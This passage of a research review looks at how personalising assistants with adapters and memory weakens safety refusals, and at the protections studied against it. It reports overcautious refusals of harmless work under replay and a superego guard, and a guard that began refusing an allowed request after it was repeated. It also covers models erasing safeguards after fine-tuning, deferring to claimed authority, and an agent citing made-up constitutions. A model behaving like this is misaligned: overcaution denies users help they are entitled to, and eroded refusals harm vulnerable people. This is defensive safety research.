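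| Training method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Projected updates (A-GEM) | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Penalty on weights (EWC) | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Penalty on activations (LwF) | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |

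Replay lowered scores on each task by one to three points. It also worked when 10% of the training data was harmful requests with harmful answers, as could happen if a user's history included such exchanges. With that mix, the harmful-answer rate after training on mathematics was 76.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.3% with replay. When harmful examples made up 30% of the data, the rates were 84.8% and 4.8%.

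The researchers tested two other model families only on mathematics. For Mistral-7B, replay lowered the rate from 83.7% to 7.1%, and the task score fell from 49.8% to 48.2%. For Gemma-2B, the rate fell from 78.8% to 4.0%, and the task score rose from 30.4% to 32.6%.

The main drawback of replay was unnecessary refusals. After training on data that included harmful examples, the models with replay refused between 9% and 16% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning looks good on this measure because a model that complies with nearly everything rarely refuses by mistake. Alssum and colleagues give no figure for the safe model before it learned the tasks, so that model may already have refused too often.

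Replay would suit personalisation in one respect, because a provider could use the same stored examples to train every user's adapter. The set can also be small. Cutting it from 250 examples to 50 raised the harmful-answer rate on mathematics only from 2.3% to 3.5%. But replay is still a weighted sum, with weight $\lambda$, so it can't guarantee refusals.

### Penalising departure from the original model

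A developer can also discourage the model from moving far from its safe starting point. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, does this for each weight separately:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is the value of weight $i$ in the safe model, and $F_i$ estimates how much that weight matters for refusing. Changing a weight with an importance of 10 adds a penalty ten times as large as changing one with an importance of 1 by the same amount.

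In tests by Alssum and colleagues, a model trained with EWC still answered 44.8% of harmful requests after learning mathematics, and its programming score was less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning. Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest a possible reason. They found that safety training makes refusals less sensitive to small changes in the weights, and that the sensitivity returns in the last layers only once fine-tuning has begun. Importance values measured before fine-tuning might therefore underrate the weights that most need protection.

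Other penalties restrict what the model computes instead of its weights. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) compares the last layer's activations on the user's data with those of the safe model. It kept harmful answers below 5% on all three harmless tasks and unnecessary refusals at 3% or less, far fewer than with replay. But when a fifth of the mathematics data was harmful, the harmful-answer rate rose to 55.6%.

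The most common version penalises changes in the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, measured by KL divergence. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that a fixed penalty of this kind barely helped. They trained adapters for three models on four subjects in succession. The penalty reduced the harmful-answer rate, averaged over the stages of training, only from 36.7% to 33.5% for Qwen2.5 and from 44.2% to 43.6% for Llama-3.1. The rate for Qwen3 was slightly higher with the penalty.

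A fixed penalty treats every training example alike. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary it with the estimated danger of each batch of examples:

$$L_t = (1-\beta_t)\,L_{\text{user}} + \beta_t\,L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

The risk score $s_t$ ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from either a small classifier that examines the model's activations before the model answers or a second language model that judges its answers. If $\beta$ can range from 0.1 to 0.9, a batch with a risk score of 0.05 gets a $\beta$ of 0.14, so the model learns almost freely. A score of 0.9 raises $\beta$ to 0.82, and the penalty dominates.

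Goel and colleagues tested the method mainly on harmful data. After training on 300 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered 96.9% of harmful requests with ordinary fine-tuning, 4.3% with a fixed constraint and 3.7% with the adaptive penalty. Qwen2.5-7B answered 96.9%, 13.7% and 5.7%, respectively. They report that the models remained competitive on general instructions and mathematics.

This is strong evidence about users who train an assistant on harmful material, but much weaker evidence about Ruth. Her recipes and running plans would get low risk scores, so the penalty would be close to its weakest while she trained her adapter. But harmless data can weaken refusals too, and a risk score based on harmful content may miss that risk.

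### Choosing which examples to train on

Bach and colleagues keep the training objective unchanged and discard the examples that seem most likely to damage the model's safety training. They identify these examples by their gradients, which give the direction and size of the change each example would make to the weights. They hypothesize that a large gradient means the safe model's usual answer differs sharply from the training answer, so learning the example may undo some of the safety training.

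For each batch, their program first removes examples on which the model's error is unusually high or low. It then calculates each remaining example's gradient size and keeps the fifth of the batch whose sizes are closest to the median. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with keeping a random fifth. The harmful-answer rate again comes before the slash and the average task score after it, both in per cent.

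| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 / 59.1 | 31.1 / 58.9 | 10.2 / 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 / 46.5 | 31.9 / 46.8 | 18.3 / 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 / 54.2 | 11.8 / 55.0 | 6.0 / 58.1 |

Training on fewer examples explains part of the improvement, but for all three models, selecting examples by gradient worked considerably better than choosing them at random. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, with rates of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but lowered task scores by one or two points. Bach and colleagues estimate that the method increases computation by 51%.

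The discarded examples, which had large gradients, often came from tasks with very short answers, unlike the model's usual wordy style. Ruth's taste for short, dry replies differs from that style in the same way, so the filter might discard the examples that best show what she wants. The filter also relies on a large supply of examples. A user with the 5.7 conversations typical of the PRISM collection would have about one left.

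Wang and colleagues look at the direction of the gradient instead of its size. They build one direction from a model trained towards safer answers and another from a model trained on harmful ones. Then they score an example $z$ by how much further its update would move the weights in the harmful direction than in the safe one:

$$R(z) = \sum_m \big(\langle u_m(z), v_m^{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle u_m(z), v_m^{\text{safe}}\rangle\big)$$

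The sum runs over the parts of the model that the adapter modifies. For part $m$, $u_m(z)$ is the example's update, scaled to a standard length, and the two $v_m$ are the reference directions. Without this scaling, examples with short answers would tend to get high scores even if they did no more damage.

To test the scores, the researchers ranked the harmless Dolly examples by score and trained a separate Qwen3-8B adapter on each of five groups of 1,000. The harmful-answer rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%, from the riskiest group to the safest. The rate fell with each safer group in 10 of 12 such tests, which covered three models, two collections of examples and two versions of the score.

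Scores from a model with 8 billion weights also ranked examples correctly for a 32-billion-weight model, so a provider could use less compute by scoring with the smaller model. The scores transferred less well between model families. When Wang and colleagues used scores from Qwen to choose examples for Llama, even the safest group produced a rate of 28.0%.

These experiments show that the score can find dangerous examples, but finding them isn't yet a remedy. Wang and colleagues did not report how well the models trained on the safest groups did at useful tasks, so those models may have stayed safe because they learned very little.

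### Confining the changes to safe directions

The last family of remedies allows the weights to change, but only in directions thought not to affect safety. The simplest version checks each update during training. A-GEM, one of the methods in the test by Alssum and colleagues, compares the gradient for the user's data, $g_{\text{user}}$, with the gradient for stored safety examples, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If the two conflict, so that their product $g_{\text{user}}^\top g_{\text{safe}}$ is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

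$$g' = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}^\top g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

Suppose a model had only two weights, with a user gradient of (−1, 2) and a safety gradient of (1, 0). Their dot product is −1, so the formula adds 1 × (1, 0) to the user gradient and gives (0, 2). The step still adjusts the second weight to fit the user's data, but it no longer works against safety on the stored examples.

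On harmless data, A-GEM kept the harmful-answer rate below 2% and lost at most about two points on any task. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the rate rose to between 7% and 17%. Learning the user's data then directly conflicted with preserving refusals, and removing one direction at each step was not enough to preserve them.

Other methods adjust the finished adapter. They compare a model before and after its safety training, treat the main directions of change as the safety subspace, and alter the adapter to fit it. SafeLoRA, one such method, did poorly when Alssum and colleagues trained on partly harmful data. The harmful-answer rate was 24.4% after training on mathematics, 35.5% after code and 72.4% after film reviews, although task scores stayed close to those of ordinary fine-tuning. *CSULoRA* (2026) keeps the part of the adapter that best matches the safety subspace and shrinks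 the other parts more the worse they match. It reports far fewer harmful answers with most of the task gains intact, but acknowledges that the subspace is only a proxy, which may be noisy or mixed up with learning unrelated to safety.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether this mixing is avoidable. They trained each of five small Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and, separately, on harmful answers. They kept only the part of each change to the weights that lay in the supposed safety subspace. This part improved mathematics more than a random part of the same size did, and also increased harmfulness more. The subspace seems to contain the directions in which any training has a large effect.

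Next they trained the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay in the supposed safety subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did the mathematics score. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered the mathematics score less, so targeting the supposed safety directions had no advantage. The changes from training on harmful answers were also never more similar to those from safety training than either was to those from useful training.

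This is consistent with the results of Goel and colleagues, whose simple classifier could predict from a model's activations whether a request would produce a harmful answer. Recognising a harmful request is easier than isolating whatever makes the model refuse it, because the activations can carry a clear signal of harm even when the weights that produce and use that signal also serve other purposes.

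Confining updates can still help. In the experiments by Bach and colleagues, O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for successive tasks at right angles to each other, cut the harmful-answer rate from 36.7% to 16.5% for Qwen2.5 and from 44.2% to 23.3% for Llama-3.1. The average task score fell by 3.4 points for Qwen2.5 and rose by 1.4 for Llama-3.1. Ponkshe and colleagues cast more doubt on the explanation for such gains than on the gains themselves. These methods may help by limiting how much the model changes overall. If so, a developer shouldn't expect them to protect refusals without also hindering learning.

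### From public tasks to one person's history

All these experiments used public collections of tasks or general instructions. A search found no studies comparing a model's refusals before and after training on one person's history, although some may exist. The closest evidence comes from adapters trained on ordinary data, where results ranged from no damage after 100 Alpaca examples to a harmful-answer rate of 66% after 5,000 mathematics problems.

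One person's adapter may do less damage, because most users supply little data and the adapters that Tan and colleagues trained for individual users modified only two matrices in each layer. But a personal history has risks that a mathematics collection lacks. It may contain answers that the assistant should never have given, and training on them would reinforce those mistakes. It may also show that the user dislikes warnings, and an adapter could learn to omit them in conversations where they matter.

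Replay looks like the most practical protection on the present evidence, since it needs only a few dozen shared examples and still works when some of the data are harmful. When a hypernetwork generates adapters from user profiles, however, there is no training for the individual user, so the developer would have to include the safety examples when training the hypernetwork and hope that the refusals carried over to every new user's adapter. Each adapter has different weights, so testing one wouldn't show whether the others still refuse.

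## Can the common rules be enforced outside the part that adapts?

A provider that can't test every user's adapter can accept that the adapted part will sometimes produce harmful outputs, and add a separate part that can block them before they take effect. This part doesn't learn from the user, so it is the same for everyone. The minimum heater setting of 60 for frost protection, described earlier, is a simple example.

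How much this design can guarantee depends on the rule. A program can compare a heater setting with 60 without error, but deciding whether an answer encourages self-harm takes judgement, and any model that does it will make mistakes.

### Shielding

Engineers have made this design precise for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues added a shield, a program that blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if unsafe.

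One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch to limit wear. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out.

Suppose the tank contains 94 litres and the valve is closed. Opening the valve breaks no rule immediately, but it would then have to stay open for three seconds. If 2 litres flowed in each second and none flowed out, the tank would be full. Starting from 93 litres, it would reach at most 99, so the shield blocks opening the valve only above 93 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the tank contains 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty three seconds later.

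A program calculates these limits in advance by treating the problem as a game in which the environment may always make the worst possible move. It finds the set $W$ of states from which the controller can avoid every forbidden state for good. In state $s$, the shield then permits the actions

$$A(s) = \{a : \text{every state that could follow } a \text{ is in } W\}.$$

For the tank, the game had 602 states and the program built the shield in less than a second.

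The set $A(s)$ depends on the rules and the state of the tank, but not on what the learner has learned. This makes shielding attractive for user adaptation. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. A home assistant could rank actions based on one occupant's habits. If it ranked heater settings 0 first, 40 second and 60 third, but only 60 was safe on a freezing night, the shield would choose 60.

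In a driving simulation, a car with a shield that blocked unsafe actions never hit a wall and learned faster than a car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training. The shield has to stay in place after training, because penalising the learner for blocked actions doesn't guarantee that it will stop choosing them.

The shield's guarantee also holds only if its model of the environment is correct. If the inlet could actually supply 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow. Some newer shields are designed to allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shields with different risk thresholds in a small simulated world where the agent must cross slippery ground near lava.

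### Limiting average harm

Developers can also build a safety constraint into a language model's training. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge separately how helpful and how harmful a model's answers were. From these judgements they trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$, whose score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Ideally, training would find the most helpful model for which

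$$C(y,x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every request } x \text{ and every answer } y.$$

Because training can't easily ensure this for every possible answer, they replaced it with a limit on the average,

$$\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0,$$

where $d$ is a safety margin. During training, a program increases the penalty for harm when the average cost is too high and reduces it when the cost is low enough.

This worked well. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to test requests fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. But a limit on the average allows individual violations. Suppose 1,000 users send the same harmful request. The assistant refuses 990 of them, at a cost of −1 each, and gives harmful answers to the other ten, at a cost of 20 each. The average cost is

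$$\frac{990 \times (-1) + 10 \times 20}{1000} = -0.79,$$

so the assistant meets the limit even with a margin of 0.5. Raising the margin to 0.9 would rule out this result but still allow four harmful answers. A shield that could recognise harmful answers perfectly would block all ten. The difference matters for adapted assistants because the harmful answers may keep going to the same few people, whose memories or adapters push the model in the same direction each time.

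*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. This condition is stronger, but it still applies to training and doesn't check each answer before the user receives it.

Checking every answer with the cost model would not have made every answer harmless either. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified answers as safe or unsafe 85.8% of the time.

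### An order of authority among instructions

A language model can also learn to follow more trusted instructions over less trusted ones when they conflict, an idea that *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) traces to Wallace and colleagues in 2024. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels. The platform's rules come first, followed by the developer's system prompt, the individual user's configuration, the user's message, and text from tools and documents. If Ruth's configuration asked for no warnings but the platform required one for a dangerous medicine, the model should include the warning.

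Developers teach this order by fine-tuning a model on examples of conflicting instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet to rewrite half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, then trained a model to follow the system prompt while still helping with whatever didn't conflict. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) reported that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked cases where two instructions set different goals. Training two open models on such cases made them follow the order more reliably on unfamiliar tasks and hardly changed their average usefulness.

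Models still don't consistently follow the order of priority among instructions. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) cites earlier research in which models often ignored the priority of system prompts but readily complied when they saw signs of authority or expertise. An accurate user profile can contain such signs, for example by stating that the user is a doctor.

The adapted model itself has to apply an order of authority, so the order isn't a separate layer either. It also settles only conflicts between instructions. A note that Ruth cooks for her housemates isn't an instruction and conflicts with nothing, so the order would not prevent intent legitimation.

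### Guards that read a written policy

A guard is a separate model or program that checks the assistant's inputs, answers or actions against the common rules. Training an adapter on Ruth's data doesn't change the guard's weights, and the provider can choose whether to give the guard her saved memories.

Many guards are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Some use a fixed list of harms, while others take a written policy as part of their input. *OwlSight* (2026) compared guards using custom rules for gpt-oss-safeguard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, and Qwen3Guard's own fixed categories. *LPG* (2026) points out that a guard that takes a written policy needs no retraining when the policy changes. A provider could therefore write the common rules once and use them to check the answers to every user.

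These guards are generally accurate but make some errors. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes one that selects the relevant part of a large policy, then judges the text against that part. It classified 93.72% of 7,033 test cases correctly and got about 440 wrong.

### Exact rules on an agent's actions

An assistant acts for its user through tool calls, which are structured commands to other programs, such as to send an email or pay a bill. Ordinary code can check these commands. A rule in *AgentSpec* (2025) consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when Ruth's agent is about to make a payment and the amount exceeds her limit of 200 dollars, the system asks her to confirm. Her adapter may have learned that she finds such questions annoying, but this can't affect the check of the amount against her limit.

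The order in which a system applies its rules also matters. *Agentao* (2026) describes a system that allows a tool call, denies it or asks the user. It applies some fixed safety checks before any rules the user has set. If a fixed check blocks a command to delete an entire disk, a user's rule allowing all file operations can't override it.

Enforcing a rule also requires reliable facts. *NOMOS* (2026) accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule that requires Ruth's consent by claiming that she gave it. *ActGov* (2026) uses a language model to extract facts, such as where a value in a command came from, but leaves the decision to fixed rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tracks how information passes from one event to another, even between agents. A designer could use this to stop an assistant from sending a shop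 anything derived from the user's medical notes.

Exact checks can even make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added a few short programs that compared an agent's tool calls with the state of a database. The agent then completed more tasks, because the checks blocked wrong changes that would have made a task impossible to finish.

But a program can apply a rule exactly even when the rule is bad. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that its rules don't prove that a policy is complete. If an assistant gains a tool for buying gift cards and nobody extends the payment rule to it, the 200-dollar limit won't apply to those purchases.

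Translating a written policy into code can also introduce errors. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that uses strong language models for the translation but can't guarantee that it is correct, especially when a rule is ambiguous. If a policy requires confirmation for "large" payments, somebody still has to choose a number. The system also checks only tool calls, so it could stop an assistant from ordering diet pills for Ruth but not from recommending them in conversation.

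### Personal values above a universal floor

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) combines user-chosen rules with fixed common ones. The user selects written sets of values, called Creed Constitutions, which cover areas such as a vegan lifestyle, Jewish dietary law or suitability for schoolchildren. The user also sets how strictly to apply each one, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute requirement). Users can share constitutions in an online marketplace and adapt other people's.

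An inner agent plans the task. Before the inner agent acts, a second language model, the superego, compares the plan with the constitutions the user has chosen and with a Universal Ethical Floor, basic rules that no user setting may override. The superego can allow the plan, block it, suggest a permitted alternative or ask the user to clarify. If Ruth chose a vegetarian constitution at level 5 and a thrifty one at level 2, the superego should block an order for beef lasagne but might accept an expensive vegetable lasagne.

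Watson and colleagues are considering resolving conflicts between constitutions by multiplying the severity of each violation by the weight of the constitution it violates, then choosing the option with the lowest total. This seems reasonable for a choice between thrift and convenience. It would be a poor way to apply the common rules, because other considerations could outweigh them, as in any weighted sum, but those rules are supposed to stay outside the calculation.

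They tested the system on two public collections, HarmBench, which contains requests for harmful answers, and AgentHarm, which contains harmful and harmless tasks for agents. The table shows their results, including the latest figures they report for harmless tasks.

| Measure | Inner model | Without superego | With superego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-answer rate, HarmBench | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 12% | about 2% |
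| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| | GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.025% |
| Harmful tasks refused, AgentHarm | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 99.4% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0% | 96.6% |
| Harmless tasks refused, AgentHarm | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 5% | about 50% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Gemini's near-perfect refusal rate is much less impressive given that it also refused half the harmless tasks, and about 75% of them before the researchers adjusted the floor's wording. With an early version of the superego, Claude Sonnet 4 refused every harmful task, but also 52.3% of the harmless ones. The researchers then told the superego, among other things, to assume that users are allowed to use their own accounts. Refusals of harmless tasks fell to the same level as without the superego, while the system missed six of the 176 harmful tasks.

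For Claude, this is a large gain in safety with no measured increase in false refusals. But the researchers revised the rules after examining results on the same collection, and they report no results on new tasks. They added only general guidance, which reduces the risk that they fitted the rules to the test but doesn't remove it.

In one of the tasks it missed, the superego allowed a post accusing a company of spying because the user might have had evidence. It misjudged another, about prescriptions, apparently because it had no information that the inner agent could send emails. As with the water tank, a check can fail because it doesn't account for everything that can happen.

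A more important limitation is that the benchmark tests used only the universal floor, without any personal constitutions. They are good evidence that a second model with a list of general rules can reduce harm, but they don't show whether the floor is still enforced when a user's constitution conflicts with it. Watson and colleagues planned to test that separately.

When they loaded 28 constitutions to plan a picnic in informal trials, the inner agent used only a few and cited others that didn't exist. A model that overlooks personal rules in a long text could also overlook the common rules, so it would be safer to check compliance with those in a separate step.

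In another trial, a constitution told the superego to answer requests on one topic with a poem about trees. The superego complied at first but began refusing after repeated attempts, although nobody had changed the rules. It complied again once the researchers edited the floor to permit the poem. Watson and colleagues see the refusals as a promising sign of resistance to manipulation, but a common rule should give the same result however many times a request is repeated.

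Newer work develops parts of the system's design. *Agentao* gives fixed checks priority over users' rules, and *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard that identifies which rules in a user-defined policy a case violates. No direct successor to the system seems to have appeared in 2026.

### What a separate layer can guarantee

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a shield needs a model of the environment and a rule that a program can check against it, and that language-model agents usually have neither. It recommends shields for dangers that designers can specify in advance, such as irreversible tool calls and access to restricted data. For these dangers, a provider can promise that the rule will hold for every user, as long as the rule is correct and the shield checks every relevant action.

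There is no such guarantee for a rule against encouraging self-harm, because the same sentence may comfort one person and encourage another, so the guard has to interpret it. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to up to 29.3% of harmful requests when it had memories. If a guard caught 90% of those answers, and its mistakes were unrelated to the assistant's, up to about 2.9% of the requests would still receive a harmful answer.

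However, the assistant's and the guard's mistakes are probably related. If intent legitimation leads the assistant to answer a dangerous request as though it were about campfires, the answer may look innocent to the guard too. If the guard catches only 60% of such answers, the rate is 11.7%, not far below the 14.5% for GPT-4o without memories or a guard. The guard would still be worth having because it would reduce harm, but it wouldn't prevent all of it.

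### False refusals and delay

Most users rarely ask for anything dangerous, so even an accurate guard can produce many more false refusals than correct ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and the assistant would comply with every request if it had no guard. A guard that catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones would block 95 harmful answers and 999 harmless ones.

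One remedy is to ask the user in doubtful cases. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a system that chooses whether to carry out an action, ask the user or refuse. Asking works well when the user is entitled to decide, for example about deleting her own files, but not when a common rule applies, because she has no authority to waive it.

Checks also take time, though the delay varies widely. The rules in *NOMOS* produce a decision in microseconds. The classifier in *Jev-Guard* takes 58 milliseconds on average, or 240 including the step that selects the relevant policy. Guards that write out their reasoning can be more accurate, but *LPG* reports that they run more than ten times slower. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a guard that can skip the written reasoning and still outperform GPT-4o-mini.

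A provider must also decide when to check an answer. Checking it only once it is complete makes the user wait longer. Watson and colleagues describe an evaluator that monitors the text as the model writes it and can stop the model partway, but by then the user may have read the harmful part.

### Should the guard have access to the user's memory?

A guard without access to Ruth's history can't take her past eating disorder into account, so it may pass a meal plan that is dangerous for her. *PSG-Agent* (2025) measures this weakness on a set of personal risks. Llama Guard 3, which applies the same standard to everyone, found 15.3% of them. The PSG-Agent system, which builds a profile of the user's vulnerabilities and adjusts its thresholds to fit, found 61.6%. More than 90% of each system's warnings were correct. The test favoured the personalised system because its cases depended on the user,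 but even that system missed more than a third of the risks.

Giving a guard a patient's profile doesn't ensure that it will use the profile properly. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards could tell if a prescription was safe for a particular patient. Standard guards reacted to the wording and to the presence of a profile instead of the facts in it. The researchers then trained guards to connect each risk with the relevant facts, such as an allergy. They confirmed that these guards used the facts by removing a patient's profile or substituting another patient's. These guards were more accurate and raised fewer false alarms than guards trained without profiles. An additional training reward helped some models find more unsafe prescriptions but made others raise more false alarms.

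Access to memory can also make a guard too lenient, through the same intent legitimation that affects the assistant. Guo and colleagues, who built PS-Bench, tried to prevent this by giving the model that checks memories a list of five warning signs, including a gradual shift in what seems normal. In other systems, leniency is intentional. In the tests for *SAFETY SENTRY*, the system was supposed to stop asking about an action if memory showed that the user had approved it in advance. That is sensible for routine changes to Ruth's calendar, but her memory should never be able to relax a common rule.

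A provider could therefore use two guards. One, $G_0$, would check the request $x$ and the answer $y$ against the common rules without access to memory. The other, $G_u$, would also receive the user's memory $M$ and look for personal danger. The system would deliver the answer only if

$$G_0(x,y) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad G_u(x,y,M) = 1,$$

where 1 means that the guard permits it. As with the two sets of permitted answers described earlier, personal information can then only narrow the choice, so $M$ can't reverse a refusal by $G_0$.

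This arrangement has drawbacks. If each guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless answers, together they may block up to 2%. Memory can still influence $G_0$ indirectly, because it shaped the answer that $G_0$ checks. $G_0$ also can't take account of a good reason in the user's history, such as a nurse's need to know which doses are lethal. A provider should therefore reserve $G_0$ for requests that no personal history could justify.

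## Should the safety rules be the same for every user?

Only a few requests are too dangerous to answer whatever the user's personal history. An assistant can safely tell most people how much of the sleeping pill zolpidem is dangerous, but the same information could help a severely depressed person to overdose. Personalised safety means judging whether an answer is safe for the particular user rather than an average one. Its supporters want an assistant to respond differently to the same question depending on who asks, which seems to conflict with having common rules at all.

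### Arguments for and against uniform rules

Most providers start with the same safety rules for every user. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice, in which a provider writes one policy in advance and trains the model to refuse whatever is unsafe under that policy, whoever is asking. There are good reasons for this approach, though providers seldom defend it at length.

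One argument for applying the same safety rules to every user is equal treatment. Vijjini and colleagues found a model that refused a maths problem only when told that the user was Muslim, and a rule that ignores identity is meant to prevent this. Kirk and colleagues warn that a personalised model with little data on someone may fill the gaps with guesses based on similar people, sorting users into categories they never agreed to. However, a uniform policy doesn't guarantee equal protection. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) reports that how often a single model resists harmful requests can differ by up to 42% depending on which group the request targets.

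Uniform rules are also easier to predict and test. Even ten yes-or-no facts about a user allow 1,024 profiles, and a developer whose rules depend on all ten facts can't test every profile.

Another problem is that users can make claims nobody can check. If typing "I'm a nurse" is enough to get information on lethal doses, the rule against giving it out restrains only honest people. A false claim matters much less when it makes the assistant more careful. For example, someone who pretends to be pregnant loses only some help with ordering beer.

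The main argument against uniform rules is that the same answer can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) makes this argument with the zolpidem example, and *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun et al., 2025) makes it with a sympathetic reply that comforts one user but pushes a suicidal user towards acting. Zhang and colleagues add that uniform rules can be too strict as well as too loose. Video game writers need violent language, and people who run anti-harassment training need to discuss insults that a general assistant may refuse to repeat.

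### Advice that takes the user's situation into account

Wu and colleagues built PENGUIN, a test that measures how much a model's advice improves when the model is given details of the user's situation. It has 14,000 scenarios, 2,000 in each of seven domains: life, education, relationships, health, social matters, finance and careers. Half come from Reddit posts, and the researchers generated the rest with GPT-4o. Each scenario combines a question with a profile of up to ten attributes, such as age, profession, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotion. In one example, an anxious 23-year-old asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love.

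Six models answered the questions with and without the profile. GPT-4o then scored every answer from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (strongly safe) on risk sensitivity, emotional empathy and user-specific alignment. Risk sensitivity is whether the answer recognises dangers in the user's situation and responds with suitable caution. Emotional empathy is whether it shows understanding of the user's feelings, and user-specific alignment is how well it fits their circumstances and needs. The safety score is the plain average of the three, so an answer that scores 2 for risk sensitivity, 4 for empathy and 3 for alignment gets 3 overall, which counts as borderline. GPT-4o always saw the full profile, even when the model that wrote the answer had not. This is sensible because the danger to the user doesn't depend on how much the assistant knew.

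The average score was 2.79 without the profile and 4.00 with it, a gain of 1.21 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues report this as a gain of 43.2%, but a percentage is hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1.

Some of the gain comes from how the answers were scored. An answer scores higher on user-specific alignment if it uses the profile, which a model without the profile can hardly do. If all three scores had started at 2.79, raising this one to a perfect 5 would have added 0.74 points to the average, so tailoring alone probably can't explain the whole gain. Empathy is also an odd measure of safety, since a kind reply to someone in debt may still recommend a ruinous loan. GPT-4o's scores did have a correlation of 0.92 with those of human annotators on a sample of 350 cases. The results are good evidence that these models gave more suitable advice when they had more information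 about the user, but weaker evidence that the advice would have prevented harm. The models, GPT-4o and five open ones, are also old by now.

An assistant seldom has a user's full profile, and few people would fill in a questionnaire before asking about a career change. So Wu and colleagues looked for the attributes that matter most. When they supplied one attribute at a time, emotion and mental health were among those that improved the scores most. But always supplying the same three attributes (emotion, mental health and history of self-harm) worked only moderately well, because the best three varied between scenarios.

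Their method for choosing what to ask is called RAISE. It looks for the set of attributes $\mathcal{U}$ that makes the answer to a question $q$ as safe as possible with at most $B$ questions to the user:

$$\max_{\mathcal{U}} \; \text{Safety}(q, \mathcal{U}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{U}| \le B.$$

Comparing many sequences of questions while the user waits would take too long, so RAISE does this in advance for a stock of example questions. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. At each step, the search picks the attribute $a$ with the highest value of

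$$Q(\mathcal{U} \cup \{a\}) + c\,\pi_0(a \mid q, \mathcal{U})\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N_b}}{1 + N_a}.$$

$Q$ is the average safety score that the search has found so far after adding $a$. $\pi_0$ is a language model's estimate of how important $a$ is. $N_a$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$, and the sum is the total number of times it has tried any of the attributes still available. The constant $c$ determines how much the search favours attributes it has rarely tried.

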